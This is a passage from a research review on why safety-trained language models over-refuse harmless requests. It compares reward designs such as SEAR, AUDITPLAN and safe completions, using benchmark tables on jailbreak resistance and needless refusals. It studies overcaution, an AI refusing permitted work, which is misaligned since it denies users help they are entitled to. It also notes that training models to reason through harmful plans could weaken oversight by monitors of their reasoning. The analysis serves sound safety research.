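−log σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) + τ ) + β Σ log cosh( ½ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] ),

where the sum covers both answers. Unlike DPO, which starts with equal weight on every pair, Suan's first term uses the probabilities themselves, so it pushes very little on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. The second term pulls both answers back towards their original probabilities.

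Answer length may explain part of the result. A ten-word refusal often has a higher total probability than a long harmful answer simply because it has fewer tokens, so Suan would skip many such pairs. This could reduce over-refusal and also explain why Suan allowed more than twice as many harmful answers as DPO. The comparison also slightly favors Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose τ partly by its XSTest results and left the other methods at their default settings.

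Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, found a related loss of helpfulness. Training a Llama 3 model with DPO on safety data alone raised its share of harmless answers from 47% to 90% but lowered its win rate on helpfulness tests from 50% to 36%. They attribute the loss to stock refusals, which let a model score well on safety while saying almost nothing.

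Who wrote the refusals also seems to matter. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, only human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate, and the two sets of safety pairs seem to have differed only in authorship. Neither set ranked stops by where they occurred in the answer. The report gives no refusal rates for either set, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The case for stopping later

Kim and Kumar argue that models over-refuse because they stop reasoning too soon. A model that avoids every unsafe reading of a request never checks whether a harmless reading fits better, and its reasoning comes to serve only as justification for a refusal already settled on. Their remedy, SEAR, rewards the model for thinking through the harmful reading before it gives a safe answer.

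A moderation tool scores the harmfulness of text between 0 and 1. For a harmful request, the rewards are

- for the reasoning, its harmfulness, up to a maximum of 0.3;
- for the answer, 1 minus its harmfulness.

Harmless requests make up half of the training set and get a single score for helpfulness. For these requests, d in the threshold is negative during the reasoning because the model earns reward for continuing.

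This took Kim and Kumar three attempts. They first added the two rewards together and gave the total to every token. The answers soon became as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests, where it made the answers less helpful. GRPO's normalization probably contributed, because when all the answers in a group are equally safe, only the reasoning reward can separate them.

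They then tried updating the model only on outputs whose answers weren't yet fully safe. The reasoning became less harmful, which was the opposite of what they wanted. In the starting model, safe answers usually follow safe reasoning, so a shared score that mostly reflects answer safety also favors safe reasoning.

In the final version, reasoning tokens get an advantage based on the reasoning reward, and answer tokens get one based on the answer reward. The model updates only on outputs whose answer advantage isn't zero. With this version, the reasoning became more harmful but levelled off, and the answers stayed safe.

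The table compares this version with two others trained on the same data. The combined score is the quadratic mean of how often a model resists the PAIR and GCG jailbreaks and how often it complies with harmless requests from XSTest, FORTRESS and FalseReject. The last two columns show how safe the model's answers to harmful requests were after an unsafeguarded model had written the first few sentences of reasoning.

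| Reward | Combined score | ClearHarm, supplied reasoning | FORTRESS, supplied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only, for every token | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards added, for every token | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

About half of the gain in the combined score came from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, and the rest came with the final version's separate rewards. On the tests with supplied reasoning, the first change accounted for most of the gain. SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, also did better on those tests than Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion, which scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on ClearHarm. Training the model to imitate written examples of the same turn from harmful reasoning to a safe answer gave a worse combined score than reinforcement learning.

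Kim and Kumar also checked whether the harmful reasoning was generic text that sounded harmful. A judge rated it about as relevant to the request as the starting model's reasoning, and could identify the right request among ten options using only the reasoning.

The evidence for the general claim is still thin. It comes from one small model, whose starting point Kim and Kumar chose because it already explored in its reasoning. They averaged the weights of four training runs because competing rewards can make results swing during training. The comparison is fair because they did the same for the other two models, but gaps of about 0.02 could still be within the variation between runs. A quadratic mean also slightly favors lopsided results, and a model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would score 0.71.

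Ten per cent of the harmless training requests came from OR-Bench. The two comparison models were trained on the same requests, but some of the outside models may not have been trained on any like them.

Another objection is that SEAR trains a model to plan harm. In a printed example about blackmail, the model reasons through ways of obtaining intimate images and making threats before it refuses. Anyone who can read the reasoning gets that material. If harmful planning were normal, software that monitors reasoning would also have more trouble detecting misuse.

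Zhou and colleagues reward nearly the opposite behavior, giving a higher score when the model recognizes the harm earlier in its reasoning. A model could do both, by recognizing a possible harm in its first sentence and then considering harmless readings. But Zhou's reward counts recognition only if the model uses it to refuse, stop or redirect, which leaves little room to reconsider. No one seems to have compared the two rewards on the same model.

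### Making needless refusals costly

The most direct way to prevent reflexive refusal is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that refusing early sometimes loses the reward b. If the harmful requests are for phone scripts, some of the harmless ones should be too. Ordinary harmless requests, such as questions about a poem, help less because the model can tell them from requests for phone scripts at the first token. RECAP's overcautious openings have a similar effect because they make the model reason its way out of a refusal.

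Training on helpfulness and safety requests together also helps. When Huang and colleagues trained on helpfulness and safety one after the other, using the best and worst of 16 sampled answers for each pair, the model won 40% of helpfulness comparisons. When they mixed the two, it won 54%, and more than 99% of its answers were harmless in both cases. They then rewrote requests so that each combined a safety problem with an ordinary need for help. A stock refusal scores badly on such a request even when part of it is harmful.

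A trainer can also charge the model for stopping needlessly, as RLBF does with its −0.5 for withdrawing harmless text. If refusing a harmless request costs e, immediate refusal is best only when

d > (b + e)(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.3, b = 1 and e = 0.5, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.5. With GRPO, though, the penalty may have no effect, because the advantages are the same with or without it if every answer in a harmless group is either useful or a refusal. The penalty starts to matter when the group includes other outcomes, such as a half-useful answer, that a refusal can score below.

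Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, charge for a wrong judgement even when the answer is safe. Their model first writes a short plan, hidden from the user, that labels the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract confidential instructions. The plan also says whether to answer. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
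|---|---|---|
| **Correct plan** | +2 | −2 |
| **Wrong plan** | −0.5 | 0 |

A malformed plan earns 0, refusing a jailbreak earns 2, and refusing any other request loses 0.5. About 40% of requests in the reinforcement learning data were jailbreaks, so a model that labeled every request a jailbreak and refused it would average about 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 2 for a model that judged every request correctly. If the judge scored only whether the answer was harmful, both models would get full marks.

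The table shows results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Jampani and colleagues measured needless refusals on 300 ordinary requests from UltraChat, a collection of conversations.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63% | 1% |
| Imitation of plans and answers | 27% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 21% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form explanation first | 19% | 10% |
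| Reinforcement learning, scores for plan and answer added together | 24% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward depends on the plan | 12% | 2% |

The last two rows used the same data, model and component scores, so the large difference between them probably comes from how the reward combined the plan and the answer. The 16% refusal rate on ordinary requests is high, and again shows how much over-refusal can arise when nothing in the reward depends on timing. But these requests weren't chosen to look dangerous, so a model that refuses 2% of them might refuse far more of XSTest.

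The plan doesn't fully control the final model's answer, which matched the plan 80% of the time. The model labeled requests correctly 72% of the time. The bottom row of the reward table also favors complying when the model has mistaken a jailbreak for a benign request, since refusing earns −0.5 and complying earns 0. A separate safety reward works against this, but a safer design would give the unsafe answer the lower score whatever the plan.

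If a model plans before it answers, a refusal at the first visible token need not be reflexive, because the model has already judged the request. But asking a model to think first may not be enough. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models from four families trained on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is unsafe, or on both. Models trained only on the explanations complied with many more harmless requests that looked harmful, and still rarely complied with harmful ones. Telling the other models to think step by step didn't close the gap. The wording of the training examples evidently mattered more than a general instruction to reason.

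### Partial help as an alternative to stopping

The threshold calculation allows only two final outcomes, a refusal or a full answer. For the phone script, a model could instead explain how bank impersonators build trust and what should make a listener hang up. That explanation would be useful to the teacher and give the thief little beyond what banks already publish.

OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages such answers because the GPT-5 reward that Yuan and colleagues describe multiplies safety by helpfulness. The reward penalizes more severe harm more heavily, and it counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for, as helpful. The model therefore has to consider what it can safely say more than what the user intends.

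To use invented numbers, if the judge gives the explanation 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, its reward is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. A bare refusal might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the working script about 0. The model can then write the explanation without first deciding whether the user is a thief or a teacher. Refusing at the first token is no longer the safest way to score well, because a helpful answer that stays safe throughout scores higher.

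Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. In both, safe completions were more helpful, improved safety on dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications), and made the remaining failures less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method itself because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

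Safe completion teaches a model to plan an answer that never becomes harmful, but the model still needs to be able to stop if it has misjudged the request and written half a script. Partial help can also be harmful when a user collects harmless-looking pieces over several conversations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the refusal but follows it with an explanation and constructive alternatives. This suits a mid-answer stop well, since the model can end the script and use the rest of its answer to explain how to recognize such calls.

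Some of the apparent gain may come from benchmarks that count only refusals. A model that replaces refusals with vague general advice scores better on them, although the user may be no better off. FalseReject at least has a middle grade that identifies such answers.

### Separating timing from safety training in general

Reports on the latest commercial models suggest that over-refusal need not grow as models become safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and less often refuses harmless ones or adds judgmental caveats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

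Claude Sonnet 5, from earlier in 2026, moved in the other direction on tests of cyber-related coding. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Each company uses its own test requests, so comparisons between companies mean little.

Users can also meet refusals that the model didn't learn. With Claude Fable 5, for example, separate classifiers hand some requests to an older model. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on requests about areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw these handovers on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

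None of these results isolates the effect of rewarding earlier stops, and no published study appears to do so. SEAR is the closest in subject, but it changes the reward for reasoning and which tokens receive it, while the answer's reward doesn't depend on when the model turns back. AUDITPLAN changes whether a safe answer needs a correct judgement. The comparison of preference losses uses finished answers that aren't ranked by stopping point. All of these results can explain over-refusal without timing, so a high refusal rate after training with a delay penalty would not by itself show that the penalty caused it.

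The three-copy experiment proposed for RLBF could separate the effect of the delay penalty on needless refusals from that of safety training in general, if it included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Safety training in general should raise needless refusals in all three copies. If the delay penalty adds to them, the copy trained with it should refuse more harmless requests than the copy that gets the same average reward for a repair with no delay penalty, and most of the extra refusals should come at the first token.

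Including two kinds of harmless look-alikes in the test could help identify why refusals rise. Some can quickly be recognised as harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Others take longer to judge, such as a page of dialogue that only at the end turns out to be for a bank's staff training. A delay penalty should increase refusals most on the slower kind, because the model has to continue for a while before it can tell that the request is harmless. If refusals rose equally on both kinds, the cause would more likely be a general shift towards refusing. Researchers should run the test with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.
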